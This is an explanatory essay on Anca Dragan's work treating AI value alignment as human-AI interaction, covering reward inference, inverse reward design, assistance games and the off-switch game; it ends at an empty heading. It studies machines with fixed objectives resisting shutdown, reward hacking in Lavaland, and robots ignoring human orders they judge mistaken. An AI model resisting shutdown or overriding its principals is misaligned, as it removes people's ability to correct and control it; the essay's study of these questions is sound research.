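# Anca Dragan on value alignment as a problem of human-AI interaction

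## Why Dragan puts people inside the AI problem

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, treats it as a problem of interaction between a person and a machine. No one can fully write down what a person wants, and the machine has only the person's words and behavior as evidence. Dragan concludes that the mathematical definition of an AI system's task, which usually includes only a machine and a world, has to include people too.

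In the abstract of her July 2025 keynote, *What to optimize for*, Dragan says she worked on robot arm motion during her PhD, on virtual assistants and self-driving cars in her lab at UC Berkeley and at the car company Waymo, and then on Google's Gemini models. At Berkeley she ran the InterACT Lab and was a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to an older profile on the website Edge, *Anca Dragan*. She joined Google DeepMind around the end of 2023. An undated profile from the safety research organization FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, gives her title as Director of AI Safety and Alignment and also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley. Conference Intel's machine-written summary of the keynote, *What to optimize for*, says she co-leads post-training for Gemini, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. She was still writing about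 safety for Google in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to that model.

### The standard definition of an agent

AI textbooks define an agent's problem with a short list of ingredients. There is a set of states, the ways the world can be, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A reward function scores outcomes. The agent then needs a policy, a rule for picking an action in each state, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

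maximize E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers mostly work on how to maximize the reward. The definition takes the reward function R as given and does not include the person who supplied it.

In January 2017, Dragan objected to this in *Anca Dragan Interview*, a conversation with Conn (2017) for the Future of Life Institute. Researchers take an agent's utility (the economists' word for reward) as known, she said, but "there is no gospel specifying utility". Some person has to specify it, and people, including AI experts, are bad at that. So the definition rests on a false assumption about people, even though it never mentions them. She gave two examples from robotics. The accepted definition of how a robot should move ignored the people around it, and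 the accepted definition of how a robot should learn from demonstrations assumed that people demonstrate perfectly.

She made the same case in "Putting the Human into the AI Equation", an essay for Brockman's (2019) collection *Possible Minds*. The essay's summary on Edge's contents page reads: "People will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere."

In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan starts from a task that a robot can already do alone and asks what changes when the robot does it to help someone. She leaves out the social side of robotics, such as how a robot's height affects people. One change is that the robot is no longer the only one acting. If it goes to the cafeteria for coffee, other people will be reaching for things in the same space and making their own decisions, so it has to coordinate its movements with theirs even when its task is fully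 settled. The other change is whose objective counts. A programmer can write a reward function for cleaning houses, but the person who lives in the house has opinions about how to clean it and how close the robot should come. Dragan thinks the robot should satisfy that end user's preferences, whatever the programmer wrote.

The second change goes deeper than the first. The standard definition allows people in the world, and an engineer can model the other customers in the cafeteria in the transition function, as obstacles that move with certain probabilities. This works poorly because people react to the robot, and their reactions depend on things a camera can't detect, such as their goals and what they think the robot is doing. Dragan expands the state to include what is going on inside the person, though she admits that the mathematics for this is very hard to write. This makes the problem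 larger but doesn't change its type. The type changes when the reward function belongs to a person who has not written it down, because the agent then has no R to maximize and has to learn about R as part of its task.

### Predicting people and working out what they want

The two changes require a car in traffic to anticipate where people will go and a household robot to work out what its owner prefers. Dragan regards these as very nearly one task, though she adds that not everyone agrees with her. She argues that people act as they do because they are trying to achieve something, so an observer that can infer what a person wants from their behavior has most of what it needs to predict what they will do next.

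Getting from behavior to wants requires a human model, an assumption about how the one depends on the other. The simplest is that people always do what is best by their own lights. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method roboticists use to infer a reward function from behavior, began with that assumption: take what the person did and search for the reward function that would make it optimal. Real people slip, though, and a method that assumes perfection has to explain every slip as something the person wanted. Dragan traces the repair to Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, who in the late 1950s treated human choice as approximate. In its robotics form it goes by the name of noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

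P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) / (the sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all the options)

The probability of a choice is thus proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes close to always choosing the best. (Dragan's spoken version has the probability proportional to the utility itself. Taking the exponential first keeps the probabilities positive even when rewards are negative.)

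Suppose a robot vacuum has a fast, loud setting and a slow, quiet one. For an owner who cares mainly about time, fast is worth 2 and quiet is worth 1. For an owner who cares mainly about noise, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the first owner picks fast with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and so picks the setting they value less about one time in four.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the two kinds of owner and sees the owner choose fast once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner is time-minded rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second choice of fast would raise it to 0.88. In making these updates, the robot is inferring what the owner wants. To predict the owner's next choice after the first one, the robot weighs both possibilities and gets a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61, for fast. Dragan's two tasks go together in the sense that the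 same calculation gives both the inference and the prediction.

β also controls how much the robot learns from a single choice. One choice of fast would raise the robot's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 at β = 5, but only to 0.52 at β = 0.1.

Her claim holds better in one direction than in the other, because knowing what people want helps a great deal in predicting their behavior, but accurate predictions don't establish what they want. An owner who picks the fast option 73% of the time may have a mild preference and choose fairly carefully (a gap of 1 between the two rewards, with β = 1), or have a preference twice as strong and choose half as carefully (a gap of 2, with β = 0.5). The formula gives identical predictions for both. The difference doesn't matter for a car that only needs to avoid a collision, but it matters for a robot deciding whether a quicker clean is worth a scratched floor,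 because that decision depends on how much the owner cares about time compared with everything else.

### When behavior looks like noise

Noisy rationality accounts for occasional slips but does badly when people are consistently wrong. Dragan's example on the Lex Fridman Podcast is Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Most people crash it again and again. A noisy-rationality model can account for such a player only with a very low β, which treats them as pressing keys more or less at random. An assistant relying on this model could then infer almost nothing from the key presses about where the player was trying to go.

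Behavioral economists have spent fifty years cataloguing the ways people act irrationally, and Dragan says that on some days the prospect of making sense of them all makes her want to switch jobs. Her more hopeful idea is to give people the benefit of the doubt. The player may be choosing sensibly based on a mistaken idea of how the craft moves.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on that idea. They kept the assumption that people are approximately rational but dropped the assumption that they plan with the true transition function. In the first stage, the player attempts landings whose target the algorithm is given, and the algorithm searches for the physics under which the player's key presses would have been close to optimal. In the second stage, it uses those physics to help the player. For each key press, it computes how the craft would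 move if the player's physics were correct, then applies the action that comes closest to producing that movement in the real craft.

The twelve people in the user study landed successfully more often and crashed less with this correction than when they flew unassisted. Dragan calls the result evidence, though not conclusive, that roboticists underestimate people when they dismiss them as noisy.

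The experiment shows that behavior which looks random can contain usable information about a person's intent, at least in a game with simple physics and a known goal during the fitting stage. Outside the laboratory, an assistant rarely has a known goal to fit its model to. A player who keeps flying into the left-hand crater may believe that the thrusters are weaker than they are, or may want to visit the crater, and the key presses could fit either explanation. The same problem arose with β and the strength of a preference. The more a model of the human can explain behavior by mistaken beliefs, the less the behavior narrows down the reward function.

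Dragan still wants to take the idea further. A standard planner uses the Bellman update, which scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the states it is likely to lead to. She describes her group's approach as breaking that update wherever a real person might depart from it. The person may misjudge the current state, be wrong about how actions change it, or plan only a few steps ahead. They may not even have settled on a reward. Someone who picks a film on Netflix may still be finding out what they like, in which case a recommender system that treats the pick as a firm preference will be mistaken.

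### Acting in order to learn

In all of these cases the machine watches while the person acts, but on a real road, whatever a car does changes what the drivers around it do. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan (2016) started from a weakness in how self-driving cars usually planned. The cars predicted the paths of other vehicles and then kept out of their way, as though those paths were fixed. A car that plans this way can wait a very long time for a gap, because it cannot account for the fact that drivers often make room for a car that starts to merge.

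Their alternative puts one optimization inside another. For any short sequence of actions u_R that the robot car might take, the inner problem finds the human driver's best response, and the outer problem picks the sequence that works out best for the car once that response is taken into account:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

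Inverse reinforcement learning on recorded human driving produced the driver's reward function R_H, which covered such things as speed, staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars. The car therefore uses an estimate of what the driver wants to predict what the driver will do next, and it replans at every step.

Some of the resulting maneuvers look like signals, although nobody programmed the car to signal. The car merged ahead of a human driver to make the driver slow down. It straddled two lanes to move the driver into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, and the human went first. When people drove alongside the planner's car in a simulator, their driving shifted in the directions the planner aimed for. However, the model behind this makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the human responds perfectly, in effect seeing the car's next few moves, and that every driver has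 the same R_H.

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), by the same four authors, relaxed the last of these assumptions. Dragan explains the difficulty with a lane change, in which the car needs to know whether the driver alongside is aggressive or defensive. Both kinds behave much alike when going straight, so a careful car can drive next to somebody for miles without learning which kind they are. In terms of the vacuum example, the two hypotheses assign the same probability to what the robot observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged.

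The planner therefore rewards the car for gaining information as well as for making progress. It keeps a probability for each type of driver and favors actions to which different types would likely respond differently. For example, the car edges toward the other lane. If the driver there slows, the planner raises the probability that the driver is defensive, and the car can complete the lane change. The experiments instead studied attentive and distracted drivers. Both in simulation and with human participants, this probing identified the driver's state better than passive observation did.

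People also draw conclusions about the robot. Someone who sees a car cut in will assume the car is aggressive and drive accordingly. Dragan describes other work in which the person's belief about the robot is part of the state, and the robot picks actions that move this belief toward the truth. This work again uses Bayes' rule, with the human as the observer.

A car that merges to make a stranger brake is a little troubling, because its planner serves its own passenger and the stranger has different goals. Dragan therefore describes traffic as a general-sum game, in which the players' interests only partly overlap. Nobody wants a collision, but each driver wants to get home first. A robot that is supposed to help a particular person is in a different position, and Dragan specifies that the driving work was about coordinating with people, not assisting them.

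### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models helping as a game between a human H and a robot R, called an assistance game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function that depends on both players' actions. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of the shared reward.

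Two features separate it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, the robot tries to satisfy the human's wants without adopting them as its own. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the shared reward is high when that person has coffee, not when the robot does. Second, both players can take the robot's ignorance into account. The robot can ask questions, or try something and see how the person responds, and the person can choose actions that teach the robot what they want. Dragan makes the same point in the 2020 interview, saying that people cannot write their objective down but can talk about it, demonstrate it and give all sorts of other signals. A reward function written by a designer is another such signal. The robot's uncertainty about θ is also the starting point for her later argument that a machine should let people correct it.

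In a small example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The person moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person likes staples very slightly better and would make two staples if working alone. A robot that assumes the person is working alone would learn from this only that θ is below one half. The average θ in that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, and the pair end up with 92 staples worth 0.51 each, a total of 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about four points overall. Making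 one of each is the better choice for any θ between roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

So the best action for someone working alone can be a poor one for teaching a robot. A method that assumes people always demonstrate what they would do alone doesn't account for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulated navigation tasks, where robots did better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after expert ones.

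The gain depends on the human and the robot interpreting each other correctly. A robot that expects to be taught will mistake ordinary actions for instruction if the person is ignoring it. The definition also assumes that the human observes θ exactly, which fits poorly with Dragan's own Netflix example, in which the person choosing a film is still finding out what they like. The 2016 assistance game can represent a person who cannot state their objective, but not one who does not yet have one.

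## A written objective as evidence of what people want

Dragan sees a designer's reward function as one more signal of what a person wants, alongside the demonstrations and other behavior in the assistance game. She told Conn in 2017 that agents should "treat human input as valuable observations about the true, underlying, desired objective". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 she called the specified reward "good evidence about what the person wants", not "gospel".

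Her reason comes from how designers work. By 2020 she had been tuning reward functions for ten years. A designer imagines some situations that seem representative, looks at what the robot does there, and adjusts the reward until the behavior looks right. Designers no longer have to write rules for behavior, but in Dragan's view much of the tuning has just moved into the reward. The robot then optimizes the same reward in other situations, where its behavior may be optimal for the specified objective and still be something nobody wanted. In an October 2023 talk, which Brown describes in *AI agents that do what we want*, her example was the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because the spell for fetching water left out when to stop.

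A specified objective is therefore good evidence about the situations its designer had in mind, and much weaker evidence about the rest.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan co-wrote, turns this into a calculation. It describes behavior by its features, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function by a list of weights, one per feature. Let w be the true weights, v the weights the designer wrote down, and M the training situations. Let φ(v, M) be the average features of the robot's behavior when it optimizes v in M. The true value of that behavior is then w · φ(v, M), the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its true weight.

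The designer is a noisily rational chooser whose options are reward functions. A designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behavior that they truly like in training:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β × w · φ(v, M)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true objective:

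P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(v, M)) / Z(w)

Suppose a designer can write one of two reward functions. One sends the robot straight across a lawn, and the other keeps it on a dirt path, where the extra time counts as a loss of 1. A designer who minds the robot crossing the lawn loses 3 when it does. With β = 1, that designer writes the path-keeping reward with probability 0.88. A designer who doesn't mind writes it with probability 0.27. If the robot starts with even odds and receives the path-keeping reward, its probability that the designer minds rises to 0.77.

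If lava exists in the world but not in the training situations, no behavior in training touches it, so the weight on lava in w affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). A designer who dreads lava would write the same reward functions with the same probabilities as one who has never thought about it. The robot's belief about lava therefore doesn't change, even if the designer's formula gives lava a weight of exactly zero.

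Z(w) is the hard part to compute because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it either by sampling a limited number of reward functions or by running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the training behavior. The second approximation works because, on this account, the written reward only indicates which behavior is good in training.

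### Why uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava

Suppose the robot starts out believing that the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The short route to the target crosses the lava, and going around lowers the reward by 2.

A robot that maximizes expected reward averages the three values, gets 0 for crossing the lava and −2 for the detour, and drives into the lava. It would do the same if it were certain that lava was harmless. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* points out that, in general, planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, so computing the uncertainty is wasted work. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −10 for crossing with −2 for the detour and goes around.

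The experiments used worst-case planning in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. One of these versions tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the specified objective in a way its designer didn't intend. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements of each square.

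The robot that inferred a range of possible objectives entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, because a classifier that has never seen lava may label it as the target. No human designers took part. The simulations also specified which situations the designer had in mind, which real designers rarely write down.

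Worst-case planning has two problems. First, the robot would go around the strange terrain even if it were a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit. Second, the rule depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the robot scores each route by how much better it is than crossing the lava, crossing always scores 0, while the detour scores 8, −2 or −12 depending on what lava is worth. The worst case for the detour is then −12, so the robot drives into the lava, even though its beliefs and its caution haven't changed. The researchers got their best results by measuring against the average behavior from training, which contains no lava.

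Asking the designer avoids both problems. If the robot could learn the true weight first, it would go around when the weight was −10 and cross otherwise, for an average reward of about 2.7. Even a robot that only maximizes expected reward would therefore give up as much as 2.7 in reward to get the answer. So uncertainty protects people when the robot is also cautious, or when it can ask and expects a useful reply. The authors expected such follow-up questions to be "key to addressing misspecified objectives".

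In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) present a system that asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons expected to be most informative. It did substantially better in test environments than inverse reward design without questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment. The system then combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation of one true objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) continues work on the cautious approach with a learner that updates less where its reward is likely to be wrong.

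### Pushes, tidy shoes and houses of cards

If a written reward is only one piece of evidence, a robot that relies on it alone ignores a lot of other information. Dragan says people "leak" information about what they want, often without meaning to.

People can reveal what they want by pushing a robot. For example, someone might push down a robot arm that is carrying their coffee mug high above the table, so that the mug won't break if it slips. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) reasoned that the person would not have pushed if the robot's motion had been optimal for them.

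Their robot first works out what motion the push was aiming at, by spreading the deformation smoothly along the rest of its path. It then adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets the step size. If the corrected path stays closer to the table, the weight on staying close to it goes up, and the robot replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

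Ten people with technical backgrounds tested this method on a real robot arm, physically correcting it to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or steer it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot than the traditional controller, and the learning robot did the tasks better. They also rated it as more understanding and more collaborative, but no more predictable. The researchers had told participants what the right behavior was, and the robot considered only two features in each task, so it never had to work out what a push was about. To run in real time, it also kept only a point estimate of the weights, so it couldn't act more cautiously when a weight was uncertain.

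The state of a room is a more unusual source of evidence about what people want. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor becomes careful at once without being told to. In Dragan's version, a robot enters her home and finds her shoes lined up on the floor. Shoes don't end up that way on their own, so somebody must have cared enough to arrange them.

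The underlying paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, including Dragan, 2019), uses the example of an unbroken vase. The algorithm considers the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived to infer which reward functions would probably have led to the room's current state. Suppose that someone who doesn't mind breakage knocks the vase over on half of their trips through the room, and a careful person never does. After one trip, an intact vase makes the careful person twice as likely as the careless one. After ten trips, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

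Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms, where it was given the physics and the relevant features. A robot told only to reach a door went around the vase. In another room, one battery was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm inferred that the owner wanted the train to keep running, and the robot fetched the next battery. Methods that penalize every change to a room could not solve the harder version of this task, because they also penalize using up a battery.

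The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. Careful and careless owners would both have left that vase intact, so its survival was no evidence of whether the owner cared about vases. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. As in the lava problem, the evidence doesn't bear on the weight, and a robot that acts on a single estimate near zero behaves as if the damage were acceptable.

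Neglect is also hard to interpret. Dragan points out that her house is messy because she put her effort into something else, not because she wants it messy.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts all of these signals into one scheme. To interpret any behavior, the robot needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a way to translate each option into robot behavior that a reward function can score. The paper calls this translation the grounding. The robot can then use the noisy-rationality formula to infer what the person wants from the option they chose.

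| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two motions | Prefer the other | The two motions |
| Pushes the arm | Push differently | The path that each push would lead to |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Stopping and staying put, against carrying on |
| Writes a reward function | Write another | The behavior each one produces in training |
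| Leaves a room in some state | Leave it in another state | The past human activity behind each state |

Under this scheme, a robot stops when someone presses its off switch and also learns from the press. It interprets the press as a choice, infers that staying still was better than whatever it was about to do, and can remember that next time.

If the signals are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative, because someone who uses the off switch has decided that a gentle push isn't enough.

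Because the scheme makes it easy to turn behavior into evidence, it also makes behavior easy to misread. The robot usually has to guess which options the person was choosing between. Someone who presses the off switch because the phone rang, for example, was not choosing between two robot motions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of the human may do more harm than good, and may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

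### Can behavior reveal what people want?

Every calculation so far assumes a known link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of watching people can establish that link. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions, with all its biases, and an observer sees only the actions.

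A vacuum owner who always picks the fast setting may like speed and choose well. They may also hate speed and reliably choose what they like least, or want nothing at all and press the fast button out of habit. All three explanations fit every choice the owner has made or will make. In this argument, the observer already knows exactly how the owner acts in every situation, so more data can't help.

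Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the observer can't find the right account by picking the simplest one, as a scientist normally would. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the habit account contains almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as an account can be. The account on which the owner hates speed and chooses badly is the sensible one with a minus sign added to the reward and another to the planner, so it is hardly more complex. The argument is partly informal, since the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about people, which observation cannot supply.

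This is less damaging to Dragan's program than it first appears, because noisy rationality with a positive β already assumes that people tend to choose what they want, and few would object to that. The argument does rule out a machine that starts with no assumptions about human nature and learns all of a person's biases from behavior alone. The lunar-lander study avoided the problem by telling the algorithm where the players were trying to land.

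Any assumption about people will be somewhat wrong, however, so it matters how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. Both concern a learner that picks the single reward function under which its human model best explains the data. In both, the error in the human model is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

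The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any error size, however small, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than that amount and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones. The reward inferred for that human has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

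The proof changes the person's behavior only at the observed actions. It adds a very tall, very thin spike of probability at each one, but only if the person has a particular true reward. The spikes are so thin that the person's overall behavior hardly changes, but every action in the learner's data falls on one. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, because someone with such a spike would favor one exact steering angle and almost never choose the angles right beside it.

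The encouraging theorem rules out such spikes by assuming that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter moves steadily in one direction, the probability of a given action may rise and then fall, but once it has fallen it can't rise again. Hong and colleagues' example is a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

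expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The actual error can still move around beneath that limit.

The researchers then tested whether this held for realistic human biases. They simulated people who overestimate their control over events, people who are short-sighted and people who are still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the human step by step from a near-perfect player toward this imitation, the learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. They found no case in which a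 small modeling error produced a terrible reward. But the learner had to find only one unknown number in each of these tasks, and the researchers also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

The theorem also doesn't resolve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. It measures how well the model predicts a person's choices given their true reward, which nobody can observe outside a laboratory. A model that assumes the vacuum owner always picks what they like least will predict every choice perfectly once it has inferred the wrong reward. Its predictions would never reveal that it is very bad by the theorem's measure.

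In a talk on December 9, 2023, Dragan called noisy rationality "completely wrong", though she said it can be useful. She thought log-concavity is probably not true of people either, "but almost". From this she concluded that improving human models will likely improve the rewards that machines learn, and that neglecting human models risks aligning AI systems to catastrophically bad rewards. She said she had worked on human modeling for a long time and made only a little progress, and she hoped that what large models have learned about human behavior might help.

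Later theory has extended this positive result to some kinds of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who act as though they had a slightly wrong reward function, or who are more or less random than the learner assumes. With enough data, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the people themselves would. This holds only if the person acts on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment. A player who misunderstands the physics generally won't, because the same mistake can look like a different preference in each new craft.

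People also change while a machine watches them. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model human error, including the lunar-lander study, assume a person's way of acting stays fixed. The 2026 paper instead tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, which is closer to Dragan's Netflix example.

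## Why uncertainty about the objective supports deference

In the lava example, the robot had a reason to ask its designer what lava was worth, if it could, because the answer might change its route. Dragan and her co-authors applied the same reasoning to an off switch. A person who reaches for the switch may have information about the true objective that the machine lacks. If so, a machine trying to serve that person does better by leaving the switch working.

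A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. A robot rewarded only for delivering coffee can't deliver any once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would remove that reason.

### The off-switch game

In their game, a machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or presses the switch. The argument for waiting has four premises:

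1. The machine tries to maximize the human's utility.
2. The machine doesn't know U, and thinks it could be positive or negative.
3. The human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative.
4. The machine has no other way to learn about U.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that under these premises deferring is always the best choice, even for a machine that is highly confident the action is good.

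The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If the human flipped a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would yield half of 2, which is worse than acting. The machine would then have no reason to protect the switch, just as it has no reason to let lightning turn it off.

Real people fall somewhere in between. If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whichever way the action would turn out, deferring yields

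0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only while e, the human's chance of error, is below 0.4, which is also the machine's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine leans toward acting, it defers only to a human who is less likely to err than it is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) likewise reduces the game to two probabilities: that a given option is better, and that the human will act rationally.

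If the machine becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time yields 8.5, so the machine acts. Even a much lower human error rate can make acting better than deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, where the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90. Booking outright yields 40, and deferring to an owner who never errs yields 40.5. If the owner errs about 1.2% of the time, the two options are equal.

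The size of the possible harm matters too. If the bad outcome in the 95% case were −100 instead of −10, acting would yield 4.5 and deferring about 8, so the machine would wait. But it would do so only if its beliefs included the possibility of a −100 outcome.

People also tend to be more careful when more is at stake, and noisy rationality captures this. A person who errs 10% of the time when an action is worth 10 or −10 would err about 45% of the time at stakes of 1, and almost never at stakes of 100. For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of deferring over the next best choice:

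advantage = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises when the action gets slightly better. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the human overruled it at random. Deference therefore gets stronger as the machine's uncertainty grows, and weaker as its best guess moves away from zero or the human's choices become more erratic. Their example of weak deference is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows better than the toddler what it should do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error.

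A machine that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result and concludes that designers shouldn't build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But designers shouldn't make a machine as unsure as possible either. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

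### When disobedience serves the person better

The off-switch game lasts one round. Dragan also co-wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017), which studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. In the paper's example, a car should hand over control if its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

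"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about the person's reward function and then does what seems best. The obedient robot can never do better than the person's own decisions. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. To get this advantage, it has to disobey sometimes. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. Less rational people eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence.

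One of their results complicates the link between uncertainty and deference. The robot most inclined to follow a person's first order kept only a point estimate, the reward function that best explained the orders so far. A robot that averages over all its uncertainty starts with a prior, its beliefs about the reward before any order, and that prior can outweigh the first order. The point-estimate robot has no prior. It was also unaffected by a wrong guess about how rational the person is, since that only rescales its estimated weights and leaves the same action ranked highest.

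All of this assumes that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Suppose a car's model includes only travel time and fuel, and its owner orders a route that is worse on both because the faster one crosses a bridge that frightens her. As long as less time and less fuel count as better, no weighting of the two makes her route the best choice, so the car will treat her order as a mistake and ignore it.

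In simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but eventually learned to ignore those features. Milli and colleagues therefore advised erring toward models with too many features rather than too few.

They also devised a check in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and tests whether its model could explain each one on its own. If too many orders fail this test, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and stays obedient. In simulation, the check improved results when features were missing and made them only slightly worse when none were. Overall, they recommended that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should err toward obedience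 for now.

### When the machine's model is wrong

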